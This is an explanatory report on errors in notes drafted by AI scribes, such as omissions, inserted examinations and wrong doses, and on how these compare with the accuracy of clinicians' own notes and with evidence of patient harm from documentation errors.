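# Errors in AI-written clinical notes, and what research on human documentation predicts about their safety

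## How does an AI scribe produce a clinical note, and when is the note faithful?

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and drafts the clinical note with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it into the patient's record. Health services also call these products ambient scribes or ambient voice technology, because they run in the background while people talk. With dictation software, an older tool, the clinician composes the note aloud. An AI scribe works from ordinary conversation, so the software largely determines what the draft includes and how it is worded.

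Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, place this change within a three-stage progression that Coiera and colleagues described in 2018. In the first stage, clinicians write notes with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, software summarizes conversations and people check the summaries. In the third, software documents alone and involves a human only for exceptions. Leung and her co-editors say medicine has been moving into the second stage over the past few years.

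### What a note is for

The main reader of a clinical note is the next clinician to see the patient, or the same one months later with no memory of the visit. In the United States, medical coders also use the note to assign the standard codes that make up an insurance claim, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, add that notes are used for quality measures, disease registries and the models that hospitals use to predict which patients are at risk. They call writing the note the "first mile" of documentation, when a consultation becomes data, and they worry that a mistake made then reaches every later use unnoticed.

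Clinical notes tend to follow a set order. *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation* describes one standard layout, SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). The subjective part is the history, the patient's account of symptoms, past illness, medicines and allergies. The objective part records the examination and any measurements. The assessment is what the clinician thinks is going on, and the plan covers treatment, tests and follow-up.

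Some parts of a clinical note are easier for an AI scribe to capture than others. The history is spoken, so a microphone can pick it up. The examination is mostly looking, touching and listening, which clinicians often do without speaking. They may not say their assessment aloud either, unless they have a reason to.

### From the room to the record

An invented consultation illustrates the steps. A 61-year-old woman tells her GP that she has had a dry cough for three weeks. She says she coughed up a streak of blood once but thinks it came from her gums. The GP asks what she takes for her blood pressure. She answers, "Ramipril, two point five milligrams," and a trolley rattles past the door as she gives the dose. The GP listens to her chest and finds nothing abnormal, but does not say so aloud, and does not look at her throat. The GP tells her that the cough might be a side effect of the ramipril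 or the tail end of a virus, and that she should come back in two weeks if it has not gone.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) reviews how AI scribes turn a consultation into text. Each stage after the microphone works only on the output of the stage before it. Later stages can guess at what an earlier one lost, but they cannot check the guess against the consultation.

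The microphone is usually in a phone, tablet or laptop. It turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and represents as numbers. In *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, a study of the US product Abridge in children's care, clinicians recorded on their own smartphones and the recordings went to cloud servers. An audio recording does not capture what nobody says, such as a nod, a wince or a swollen joint the clinician feels. Some products also clean the audio. The July 2026 version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether the processing removes background noise, long silences or stretches that seem irrelevant. In the invented consultation, the chest examination leaves a few seconds of near-silence, and the trolley drowns out the words "two point".

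Speech recognition software then converts the signal into words. When several wordings fit a blurred stretch of audio, it picks the one that the sound and its training data make most likely. Overlapping voices, accents and clinical vocabulary all make this harder, and Kuhn cites work on home-health visits in which software transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients. The patient's answer is transcribed as "ramipril five milligrams", which doesn't look wrong because it is a real dose of a real drug.

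The software also has to work out who spoke. It groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each with a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, which labels both speaker and language word by word because consultations there can mix English, Mandarin and Malay. Even when the words are transcribed correctly, a labelling error can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a father's heart attack into the patient's own. In this case the labels are correct.

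Next, a language model drafts the note by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text, based on the transcript and on instructions about format, often a template with fixed headings. Ten minutes of talk have to fit into a few lines, so the model must leave most of it out. It can also add things that did not happen. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, and two of the products generated physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally come at this point but was impossible, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. A plausible reason is that clinical notes rarely have a blank examination section, so a program that produces likely text will tend to fill one. NHS England warns of a related error, in which a patient's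 hypothetical remark is recorded as a confirmed diagnosis.

For the woman with the cough, the model condenses the history to a three-week dry cough and leaves out the blood, perhaps because she played it down. Under the examination heading, it adds normal findings for the chest and throat.

Many scribes use more than audio. If a health service has connected the scribe to its records, the software may start with the patient's name, the date, a medication list and past diagnoses. Fox and colleagues gave their three products no patient record, and some of the notes contained invented identities and dates, details that a record would normally supply. Prefilled data can therefore prevent errors, and might have corrected the ramipril dose if the record listed 2.5 mg. It can also cause errors. If a hospital doctor had changed the dose last month and nobody had updated the list, the scribe could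 have written the old dose instead of the one the patient said. In the note, a line copied from the record is hard to distinguish from something the clinician and patient discussed that day.

Last comes sign-off. NHS England tells services to make sure that users review and approve any output before anything further happens with it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, explain why this check is uneven. To catch a false statement, the clinician only has to recognise that something on the screen is wrong. To catch an omission, the clinician has to remember something that is not on the screen, possibly after several more patients. The GP in the example gets to the draft at the end of the morning, finds it fluent and signs:

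> History: dry cough for three weeks. Takes ramipril 5 mg.
> Examination: chest clear. Throat normal.
> Assessment: possible side effect of ramipril, or post-viral cough.
> Plan: return in two weeks if no better.

Leaving out the blood is an omission. The throat examination is an insertion because it never happened. The ramipril dose is a wrong output because the patient did mention the drug, but the note gives the wrong amount.

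### Faithful to what?

A note is faithful when it agrees with what people said and did in the consultation, whether or not the clinician was right. If the cough turns out to be unrelated to ramipril, the GP's suspicion was mistaken, but the note that recorded the suspicion was still faithful on that point.

Researchers rarely have access to the consultation itself, so they usually judge a note's faithfulness by comparing it with a transcript or by asking raters whether it looks like a good note. The two methods produce different results for the same few lines.

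| In the signed note | Against the transcript | Against what happened in the room | Against what a good note should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of blood | Omission | Omission | Gap |
| "Throat normal" | Insertion | Insertion | Looks complete |
| "Ramipril 5 mg" | No error | Wrong output | Looks complete |
| "Chest clear" | Insertion | No error | Looks complete |
| No smoking history | No error | No error | Gap |

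The wrong dose passes the transcript check because the transcript contains the same mistake. An auditor with the recording might catch it, if the noise of the trolley didn't drown out the dose. "Chest clear" is true, since the GP listened and the chest was clear, but the GP didn't say so aloud, so a reviewer with only the transcript has to treat the line as unsupported. If the GP had heard crackles and not mentioned them, the transcript and draft could have been identical and the line dangerously false, and only the GP could tell the two cases apart.

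Fox and colleagues checked notes against transcripts. In a face-to-face visit, this method cannot always distinguish an examination the AI invented from one the clinician performed without describing it aloud. The telephone calls in their study give clearer evidence because no physical examination took place. Transcripts are not always available for such checks, since some products do not store recordings or transcripts, according to GAO.

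The smoking history shows why faithfulness is a limited standard. The GP never asked about smoking, so a faithful note cannot include it, though any colleague reading about a three-week cough would want to know. Rating scales assess this kind of quality. In the best known, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), raters score a note on several attributes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in outpatient clinics, defines each one. An accurate note is free of incorrect information, and a thorough one is free from omission and covers the issues that matter to the patient. Other attributes include being organised, comprehensible and succinct, so the total score combines accuracy with presentation. In that evaluation, the AI notes scored slightly below the clinicians' notes on accuracy, well above them on organisation,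 and higher overall. The 18 pairs of notes are too few to settle which kind is better, but they show how better organisation can offset lower accuracy in the total score.

### Sorting the errors

Much of the research on scribe errors uses or resembles a classification scheme from *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose and colleagues, 2025). They designed it for generative AI in health care generally, with separate error types for inputs and outputs, and tried it on a scribe and on chatbots that answer patients' questions. Biro and colleagues then used four of its classes to sort the errors of two commercial scribes, with examples from the medical residents who reviewed the drafts.

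An omission leaves out key information; one draft recorded an ear examination but not which ear was examined. An addition puts in something inappropriate or irrelevant; one note listed a patient as taking a drug for flare-ups when the patient had not mentioned any recent ones. A wrong output is an incorrect statement, such as contrast dye attached to the wrong test. The fourth class, irrelevant or misplaced text, is correct but does not belong; the resident complained that the draft "harped on" steroid injections that did not matter.

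The boundaries between these classes are loose. As worded, "addition" includes irrelevant text, which has its own class, although the flare-up example is about content with no basis in the visit. "Insertion" is a better word for that narrower idea. The classes also describe what is wrong with the note, not which step caused it, so the ramipril error counts as a wrong output even though it began as noise in a corridor. Some failures fit the classes badly. Fox and colleagues found one they could not place in any published scheme, in which a clinician explicitly took back a treatment and two products recorded it as care the patient had received.

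A larger gap is framing, the choice of emphasis, order, certainty and wording. Suppose the GP's assessment had come out as "Ramipril cough; post-viral cough also possible." The GP gave the two causes equal weight, but this version makes one the diagnosis and the other an afterthought. A strict reviewer might call that a wrong output, but many would let it pass, and the next doctor might stop the ramipril and look no further. Kuhn lists overstated certainty and undue emphasis on secondary concerns among the faults that arise in drafting. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, in *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, reviewed 27 articles and concluded that AI summaries tend to favour clinical information, sometimes at the expense of the patient's own story of the illness. A note can do this without containing a false statement or omitting a fact that a reviewer would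 call key.

### How many clinicians use scribes

Use of AI scribes has grown quickly, though the figures depend on who answers and what the question counts. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 UK GPs and found that 40% used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. Another 23% had used one and stopped. The GPs named 34 products, and most current users had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation. Blease and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025 and found that only 14% used one. Men were overrepresented in Derksen and colleagues' sample compared with the workforce, but weighting the results raised their estimate to 43%, so that imbalance does not explain the gap. Doctors who already use scribes may be more willing to fill in a survey about them.

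AI scribe use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025 among Australian GPs who answered polls by newsGP, their professional college's news site (Wisbey, 2025, *GPs AI scribe use doubles in one year*).

American figures often count institutions. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals with record systems from Epic, the country's largest supplier, had adopted ambient AI by June 2025. That figure includes every hospital in a health system that had installed a product or was still installing one, so a hospital can count as an adopter even if most of its doctors type their own notes. Counts of individuals are lower. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* reported that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres had taken up a scribe. In the American Medical Association's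 *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, a category that can include physicians who have never used a scribe during a consultation.

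## How accurate were clinicians' own notes?

Before AI scribes, most clinicians typed or dictated their own notes, often after the patient had left. Whether a scribe makes the record better or worse depends on how accurate those notes were. To measure that, researchers have to compare the notes with the consultation, by observing or recording it, and few have done so. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, attribute this to the expense, doctors' resistance to auditing, and a wish to preserve the image of the infallible physician.

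Researchers can get an honest sample of notes by sending trained actors to pose as patients. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with audio that the actors secretly recorded during visits based on four scripted cases. All the physicians worked for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. The notes contained 636 errors, about six per note, and 90% of notes had at least one. In 455 instances the physician left out a finding from the visit, and in the other 181 the physician recorded one that had not occurred.

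Omissions outnumbered insertions by about five to two. Saul Weiner and his co-authors caution against generalising the exact rates from a small group of doctors in one health system. A hidden microphone also cannot pick up anything a doctor does silently, so some of the 181 insertions may have been real examinations.

### Examinations that nobody saw

Berdahl and colleagues dealt with the silence problem by having observers shadow emergency medicine residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, at two US teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The researchers told the residents that this was a time-and-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients, and revealed the real purpose afterwards. Three of the twelve residents then withdrew, leaving nine residents and 180 encounters.

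The researchers checked two sections of each note. One was the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in up to 14 body systems, meant to catch problems the patient has not mentioned. The doctors documented a median of 14 systems per patient, but the audio supported a median of five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. The share was this low partly because over half the notes said that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored those blanket statements, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%.

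For the other section, the physical examination, observers ticked off each manoeuvre on a checklist as they watched. They confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body systems for which the note described something an onlooker could see.

UCLA announced these results under the headline *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*, which overstates them. Berdahl and colleagues tested only two sections, both chosen because prefilled text is common there, and left out the story of the illness, the assessment and the plan. They checked only whether the doctor had covered a body system, not whether the recorded finding was right. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a manoeuvre that another doctor would notice, and some doctors may have gone back to a patient without an observer. But the scoring favoured the doctors, because when a symptom could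 belong to several systems, the researchers chose whichever reading made the note look more accurate.

The unsupported examinations were mostly of parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat. Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they failed to confirm 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations, but 22 of 26 of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors seem to have examined the parts relevant to the visit and documented others without examining them. This is less of a problem for the patient's care that day than for a colleague who later reads the note and assumes that somebody examined the throat.

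A second VA study, led by a different Weiner, used real patients who knew they were being filmed. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 primary care visits with 11 clinicians, and two reviewers compared each note with a transcript. Nearly half the notes contained information or observations that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but did not. Yet the reviewers gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy on the PDQI-9, so a respectable score on that scale evidently doesn't rule out a good deal of unsupported content.

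### What clinicians left out

Michael Weiner and colleagues also recorded whether the patient or the clinician first raised each issue, and whether it was biomedical or psychosocial, such as trouble affording food. For psychosocial issues, the reviewers judged 92% of notes thorough about what the clinician had raised and 45% thorough about what the patient had raised. For biomedical issues, the figures were closer, at 49% and 31%.

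The 92% and 45% are shares of notes rather than of issues, and a note could fail by leaving out a single aspect of the discussion. Every percentage is also out of all 49 notes. Unless clinicians raised a psychosocial matter at every visit, some notes presumably passed because there was nothing to leave out, which would inflate the 92%. The direction of the psychosocial gap is plausible and matches the biomedical figures, but its size is uncertain.

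Notes matched the transcript on patient-raised issues in 63% of cases, but on clinician-raised issues in only 43%. In this small sample, notes were more likely to omit the patient's concerns, but more likely to include details that the transcript did not support when describing the clinician's.

The clearest figures on omission come from *Lost in transcription*, for which Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside reviews during surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals. On these rounds a senior surgeon usually leads the discussion and an intern, a doctor in the first year after medical school, writes the note. The intern is a rare human parallel to an AI scribe because the intern mainly records what other people say.

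Before the notes were compared with recordings, a senior clinician who was not on the team rated the importance of each point in the discussion, and other clinicians reviewed the ratings. A point was major if leaving it out would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery. Of 1,230 major points, the interns recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and left out 28.3%. (The 32.4% given as omitted in the paper's abstract includes the points recorded incorrectly.) They left out 40.6% of minor points, so they favoured major points, though not by a wide margin.

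The incorrect entries were few, but some were alarming. A surgeon said that a patient's urinary drain should come out because every line is an infection risk, and the intern wrote "Catheter and drain to stay insitu". Another patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". An output of 100 mL from a stomach tube was recorded as 600 mL. All three entries would look ordinary to the next reader.

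Earlier research suggests that how often clinicians leave something out of their notes depends heavily on the kind of information. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports, none later than 2004, that compared direct observation of clinicians with indirect evidence such as medical records. In one, a study of GPs in Nottinghamshire, the records showed 83% of the GPs' blood pressure checks, but only 31% of their advice about smoking and 29% of their advice about alcohol. In a much larger study in Ohio, the figure ranged from 92% for laboratory tests to 8% for advice about diet. Advice, unlike a test or measurement, produces no result that somebody has to record, so it is missing from the notes unless the clinician decides to write it up.

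Records can make care look worse than it was. In *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, Luck and colleagues (2000) scored doctors' visits with actors posing as patients twice, once from the actors' checklists and once from the charts. The doctors had carried out 68% of the recommended care according to the actors and 54% according to the charts. But the charts also recorded as done about 19% of the necessary steps that the actors reported the doctors had skipped.

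### What patients find when they read their notes

Patients in the United States have a legal right to read their notes, and they can check them against their own memory of the visit. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three US health systems in 2017. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, not counting typing errors. Of those, 42.3% called the worst mistake serious, including 9.9% who called it very serious. About 9% of all the patients who had read a note therefore reported a serious mistake, including about 2% who reported a very serious one.

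These rates are per patient, and they were higher among patients who had read more notes. Of those who had read a single note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. Of those who worked in health care, 30.9% reported a mistake, compared with 19.4% of everyone else, perhaps because they knew what to look for.

Bell and colleagues classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. Of these, 27.5% involved diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14.0% medicines or allergies. A pianist who had booked an appointment for hand pain found that the note recorded no hand pain. Another patient's ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread, was recorded as "disseminated cancer", and a second doctor sent condolences. In 6.7% of the descriptions, patients objected to a discussion or statement in the note that, as they remembered it, had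 never happened. These reports resemble what the recordings show.

Nobody checked these reports against the records, and some may be disagreements about what a diagnosis means. Only 21.7% of the people invited replied, and someone who has found a mistake has more reason to reply. But patients also miss errors, because few could tell whether a description of their heart sounds was right, and a patient who trusts the doctor may not read closely.

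Survey results elsewhere vary widely. In the UK, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* reports that 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* reports that 47.9% of 6,157 people in four countries had, ranging from 21% in Estonia to 51% in Sweden. Both surveys asked about the whole record, and the errors UK patients reported included wrong appointment details, so neither figure can be used as an error rate for visit notes.

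Some patients complain about how their records describe them. Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026), in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, analysed 1,655 comments that patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala attached to their records between 2015 and 2021. About 36% concerned something the patient thought was wrong or missing, or disagreed with. One patient wrote that the record should say the left foot, not the right. Another was upset at being described as indecisive and unrealistic about their own condition, a description that no recording could prove or disprove.

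### Why clinicians omit things and record too much

Neither the VA study nor the surgical study clearly shows that forgetting causes omissions, though it is the obvious explanation. The VA clinicians had up to 24 hours to finish a note, and Michael Weiner and colleagues think that delay makes omissions more likely. In their data, clinicians who usually finished promptly did not write visibly better notes, although 11 clinicians are too few for a real test. The surgical interns had less to remember because their job was to take notes during the round, but they still left out more than a quarter of the major points.

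Divided attention may explain more of the errors. Treloar and colleagues describe interruptions, parallel conversations and time pressure while the intern is trying to follow a discussion and write it down. Some interns coped much better than others, with accuracy on major points ranging from 35.5% to 88.9%. Those further into their intern year did no better. Clinic visits are crowded too. Michael Weiner and colleagues cite a US study in which the median office visit covered six topics in less than 16 minutes.

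Clinicians leave some things out of their notes deliberately. They may think that an issue is already settled, that something else matters more, or that a patient's housing problem is a social worker's job. Notes are partly meant to be selective, since a record of everything would be as slow to read as a transcript. A reviewer who counts every unrecorded remark as an error will find far more errors than one who counts only the remarks that matter, even when both review the same clinician's notes.

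In the United States, billing rules gave doctors a reason to over-document. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, tied doctors' payment to what they documented. The number of body systems in a note helped determine how much a doctor could bill for the visit. A doctor who asked about five systems and recorded 14 could justify a larger bill, and a template or stock phrase could add the extra nine with almost no effort.

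In the actor study, Saul Weiner and colleagues compared the billing level each note would support with the level the recording would support. The note supported a higher level in 21 visits and a lower one in 4. The notes supported level 4, the second-highest level for an office visit, in 40 visits, but the recordings supported it in only 23. Careless mistakes alone would be unlikely to raise the level so much more often than they lowered it.

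An ordinary billing audit compares each claim with the note, so it would not catch a note that describes an examination that never took place. *Improper payments for evaluation and management services cost Medicare billions in 2010*, an audit of this kind by the US health department's inspector general, reported that 42% of claims for these services had the wrong code, some too high and some too low.

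But billing cannot be the whole explanation. VA doctors are on salary, so inflated notes are unlikely to have raised their pay. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure changed how doctors documented, and found that each doctor behaved much the same at both. That looks more like a habit, probably learned in training. Doctors seem to know about this habit. In a survey summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011), more than half of the physicians who answered had engaged in questionable practices, such as recording information they had not personally obtained or writing notes on patients they had not seen.

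Several of these researchers saw recording as a possible remedy. In the interview *How Often Does Doctor’s Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, Berdahl suggested that an accurate transcript made from audio could be much more valuable to patients than the current system. Treloar and colleagues raised the possibility that AI could help write notes, and Michael Weiner and colleagues imagined software that listens for concerns a clinician might overlook.

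### What these figures can be compared with

The 90% of VA notes with an error can't be meaningfully compared with a published error rate for an AI scribe unless we know how much each note had to cover. The surgical interns dealt with about nine major points per bedside review and got 67.6% of them right. If errors fell at random, only about 3% of their notes would have every major point right, so "68% accurate" and "97% of notes contain an error" could describe the same work. Longer consultations raise the share of notes with an error even when the writer is just as careful.

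The studies also differ in what they were able to detect.

| Study | Evidence used to check the note | What the main result counts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul Weiner and colleagues | Hidden audio | Findings omitted or inserted | Whether a silent examination took place |
| Berdahl and colleagues | Audio and an observer | Body systems confirmed | Errors in the assessment and plan |
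| Michael Weiner and colleagues | Transcript | Notes that meet a standard | Whether a silent examination took place |
| Treloar and colleagues | Video | Discussion points recorded | Anything the intern inserted |
| Bell and colleagues | The patient's memory | Patients who found a mistake | Errors a patient cannot recognise |

Even video is an imperfect reference standard. Of the 15 reports Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, only one tested how much its direct method could detect. In that study, video captured a median of 48% of what the researchers were looking for, and as little as 10% for some actions.

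Checking notes against a transcript also penalizes clinicians more than AI scribes. A clinician can properly record findings from a silent examination or something remembered from last year, while a scribe working only from audio would have to guess at either. Clinicians' and scribes' notes could therefore contain the same number of unsupported statements even if the clinicians had recorded real observations and the scribes had invented theirs.

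The human notes in these studies were also finished documents, so they should be compared with AI-drafted notes that the clinician has corrected and signed. Errors in a raw draft indicate how much work the reviewer has to do, but not how many errors remain in the record.

Berdahl and colleagues and Saul Weiner and colleagues all collected their data before Medicare's new documentation rules for office visits took effect in 2021. If the old rules drove much of the over-documentation, American doctors may now over-document less than these figures suggest. Doctors in countries without such rules may never have over-documented as much.

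The older studies show that clinicians' notes are not reliable enough to check an AI draft against. If the draft mentions a symptom that the clinician's note lacks, the software may have invented it or the clinician may have left it out, and only the recording can show which. A fair comparison needs both kinds of note from the same consultations, and reviewers should apply the same reference and review standards to both.

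## How do errors in notes harm patients?

An error in a note harms a patient when a later reader relies on it and gives a treatment the patient should not have, or withholds one the patient needs. This may happen the same afternoon or years later, and the reader may never have met the person who signed the note.

### One false allergy

In another invented case, a 58-year-old man sees his GP about a sore knee and mentions that he avoids aspirin because it gives him heartburn. The AI scribe drafts "allergic to aspirin" and the GP signs the note. A colleague updating the record adds aspirin to the man's allergy list. The error is harmless for eight months because no one has reason to give him aspirin.

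Then he arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and a heart tracing suggests a heart attack. Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot. Guidelines recommend starting it as soon as possible in this kind of emergency, according to *ASA Allergy and Desensitization Protocols in the Management of CAD*, a review of treatment for heart patients who react to aspirin. The doctor tries to prescribe it and gets an allergy warning. The doctor might be able to resolve the question by asking the man what happened when he took aspirin, but he may be too ill to answer, or he may have read his own record and say he is allergic. The doctor then has to choose between withholding a drug the man urgently needs and risking a possibly severe reaction. Other drugs can only partly replace aspirin. A patient who gets a stent needs two anti-clotting drugs, and according to the review, the only combination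 approved in guidelines includes aspirin.

Even a careful clinician can blur the distinction that the scribe lost. *Fast-Track Aspirin Odyssey* cites a definition of aspirin intolerance that covers both proven hypersensitivity and severe indigestion from low doses. The definition comes from NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the NHS. The two conditions call for very different decisions in a heart attack.

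Meanwhile, the error spreads from one document to the next. The emergency doctor writes "aspirin allergy" in the admission note, the ward team copies it, and the discharge letter carries it back to the GP. A cardiologist who looks the man up a year later finds the allergy in four documents by four authors and has good reason to believe it, though all four entries come from one remark about heartburn. Such copying is common. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, found text from another author in 46% of the intensive care notes they reviewed.

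An error harms a patient only if every step goes wrong, so most errors in notes hurt nobody. The GP could have caught the error at sign-off, the man might never have needed aspirin, or the emergency doctor might have asked the right question in time. The dangerous errors tend to involve facts that a later clinician will act on without checking, such as allergies, doses, diagnoses and test results.

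Omissions are harder to catch, because the next reader sees nothing to question. MedPro Group's *The Role of Documentation in Malpractice Cases with Clinically Severe Patient Outcomes* (2023) describes a missed case of colon cancer that had spread. The first scan showed an abnormally thick bowel wall, but the radiologist left it out of the report.

### What a recorded penicillin allergy does

Researchers have measured part of the path from an error in the notes to patient harm for penicillin allergies. Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018) report in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* that about 95% of people with a reported penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when an allergist assesses them. They used UK general practice records to follow 64,141 adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy and 237,258 similar adults who had taken penicillin and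 had no recorded allergy to it.

Over about six years, the people with a recorded penicillin allergy received prescriptions for macrolides, a common substitute, roughly four times as often as those without one. They also had a 69% higher rate of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and a 26% higher rate of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. Blumenthal and her co-authors estimated that the substitute antibiotics accounted for 55% of the extra MRSA risk and 35% of the extra *C. difficile* risk.

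The absolute risks were small. The estimates imply about five extra cases of MRSA and three of *C. difficile* for every 10,000 people who carry the allergy label for a year. A doctor treating one of those infections would have little reason to connect it to an allergy label in an old record.

People with an allergy label may differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) also note in *Association between penicillin allergy labels and serious adverse events in hospitalized patients* that some studies found no harm from false labels. According to *Improving antimicrobial stewardship with penicillin allergy testing*, no one has established that removing a label reverses the harm. Many of the false labels also began with a mistaken judgement, such as taking a viral rash for a drug reaction, which the clinician then recorded accurately. An AI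 scribe would produce a false label in a different way, but the next prescriber would see the same warning.

### Malpractice claims

Court records contain clearer cases of people acting on written errors. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes several from the United States. In one, an outside transcription service typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8 in a discharge summary, and the patient died. In another, a hospital patient with a history of seizures received 150 mg of an anti-seizure drug instead of 1,500 mg after a similar error, and had a seizure that caused permanent damage. A woman with low potassium went home with printed instructions for high potassium. Staff had told her to take more of her supplement, but she followed the sheet and took less, and her heart stopped.

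Errors in notes can also cause harm that isn't physical. One woman could not get life insurance because her chart recorded a history of substance abuse, even though she had denied it and disproved it.

In other lawsuits over documentation, the note did not cause the injury. In one case, a doctor told a breathless woman with a worrying blood test to go to the emergency department, but did not write this down. The woman went home instead and died of a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor settled for $2 million because she could not show that she had given the advice.

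Statistics on malpractice claims mix these two situations. The largest analysis comes from CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals and pools claims data from insurers covering about a third of US cases. Its *National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024) reports at least one documentation failure in 20% of more than 65,000 cases closed between 2014 and 2023. According to CRICO's *For the Record* (2024), 50% of the cases with a documentation problem involved severe injury or death, compared with 41% of the others, and their odds of a payout were 140% higher. Odds exaggerate differences between common outcomes. In surgery, cases with a documentation problem were about 1.7 times as likely to end in a payment as those without one (53% compared with 31%).

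MedPro Group, another insurer, found documentation problems in 25% of its most severe cases, 18% of medium-severity cases and 12% of the mildest. MedPro is a partner in CRICO's data project, so the two analyses may overlap and should not count as independent confirmation.

MedPro counts a problem as a factor if it appears to have contributed to the injury, helped to start the lawsuit, or affected how the case ended, so these figures do not by themselves show that bad notes injure people. The company says poor documentation generally does not directly cause poor outcomes. *Tipping the Scales*, from a third insurer, COPIC, says most claims are not mainly about documentation.

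Poor notes would also be overrepresented among claims even if they had never hurt anyone. Lawyers often decide whether to take a case purely on the quality of the documentation, according to Ghaith and colleagues. In court, they use weak notes to portray the clinician as careless, as a claims specialist explains in CRICO's *Documentation Benchmark*. Severely injured patients may also have had longer and more complicated care, which leaves more notes in which to find a fault. Claims leave out people who were harmed and did not sue, perhaps because they never learned that the note was wrong.

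### Incident reports

Hospitals and clinics also collect staff reports of incidents, including some that never reach a lawyer. According to *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, which used the national database for England and Wales, staff there usually file these reports voluntarily and judge the severity of the harm themselves. The reports are therefore useful for learning how things go wrong, but poor for estimating how often they do.

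An English investigation, summarised in Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail*, described harm from bad communication at discharge. Some hospitals sent discharge summaries before the patient's care had finished, so the GP received outdated or inaccurate information. There is less evidence for general practice, where many doctors now use AI scribes. *A cross-sectional mixed methods study protocol to generate learning* cites systematic reviews that found little research connecting errors to harm in primary care.

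Errors in human-written notes have killed and injured patients, but nobody knows what fraction of errors leads to harm, so we cannot convert an error rate for AI scribes into a number of injuries.

### Known cases involving AI scribes

The best-known British cases come from Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 accounts from a survey that anyone could choose to answer. One patient, who works in health care, found an AI-written summary that said she had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Her test result was "null demyelination", meaning none. She pointed out the mistake, was told it was a typo, and eventually got it corrected.

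The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes three more cases from Healthwatch. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another left out a consultant's instruction that the patient get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Prozac instruction was an invented fact, although The Next Web comments that nobody in these cases was misled by one.

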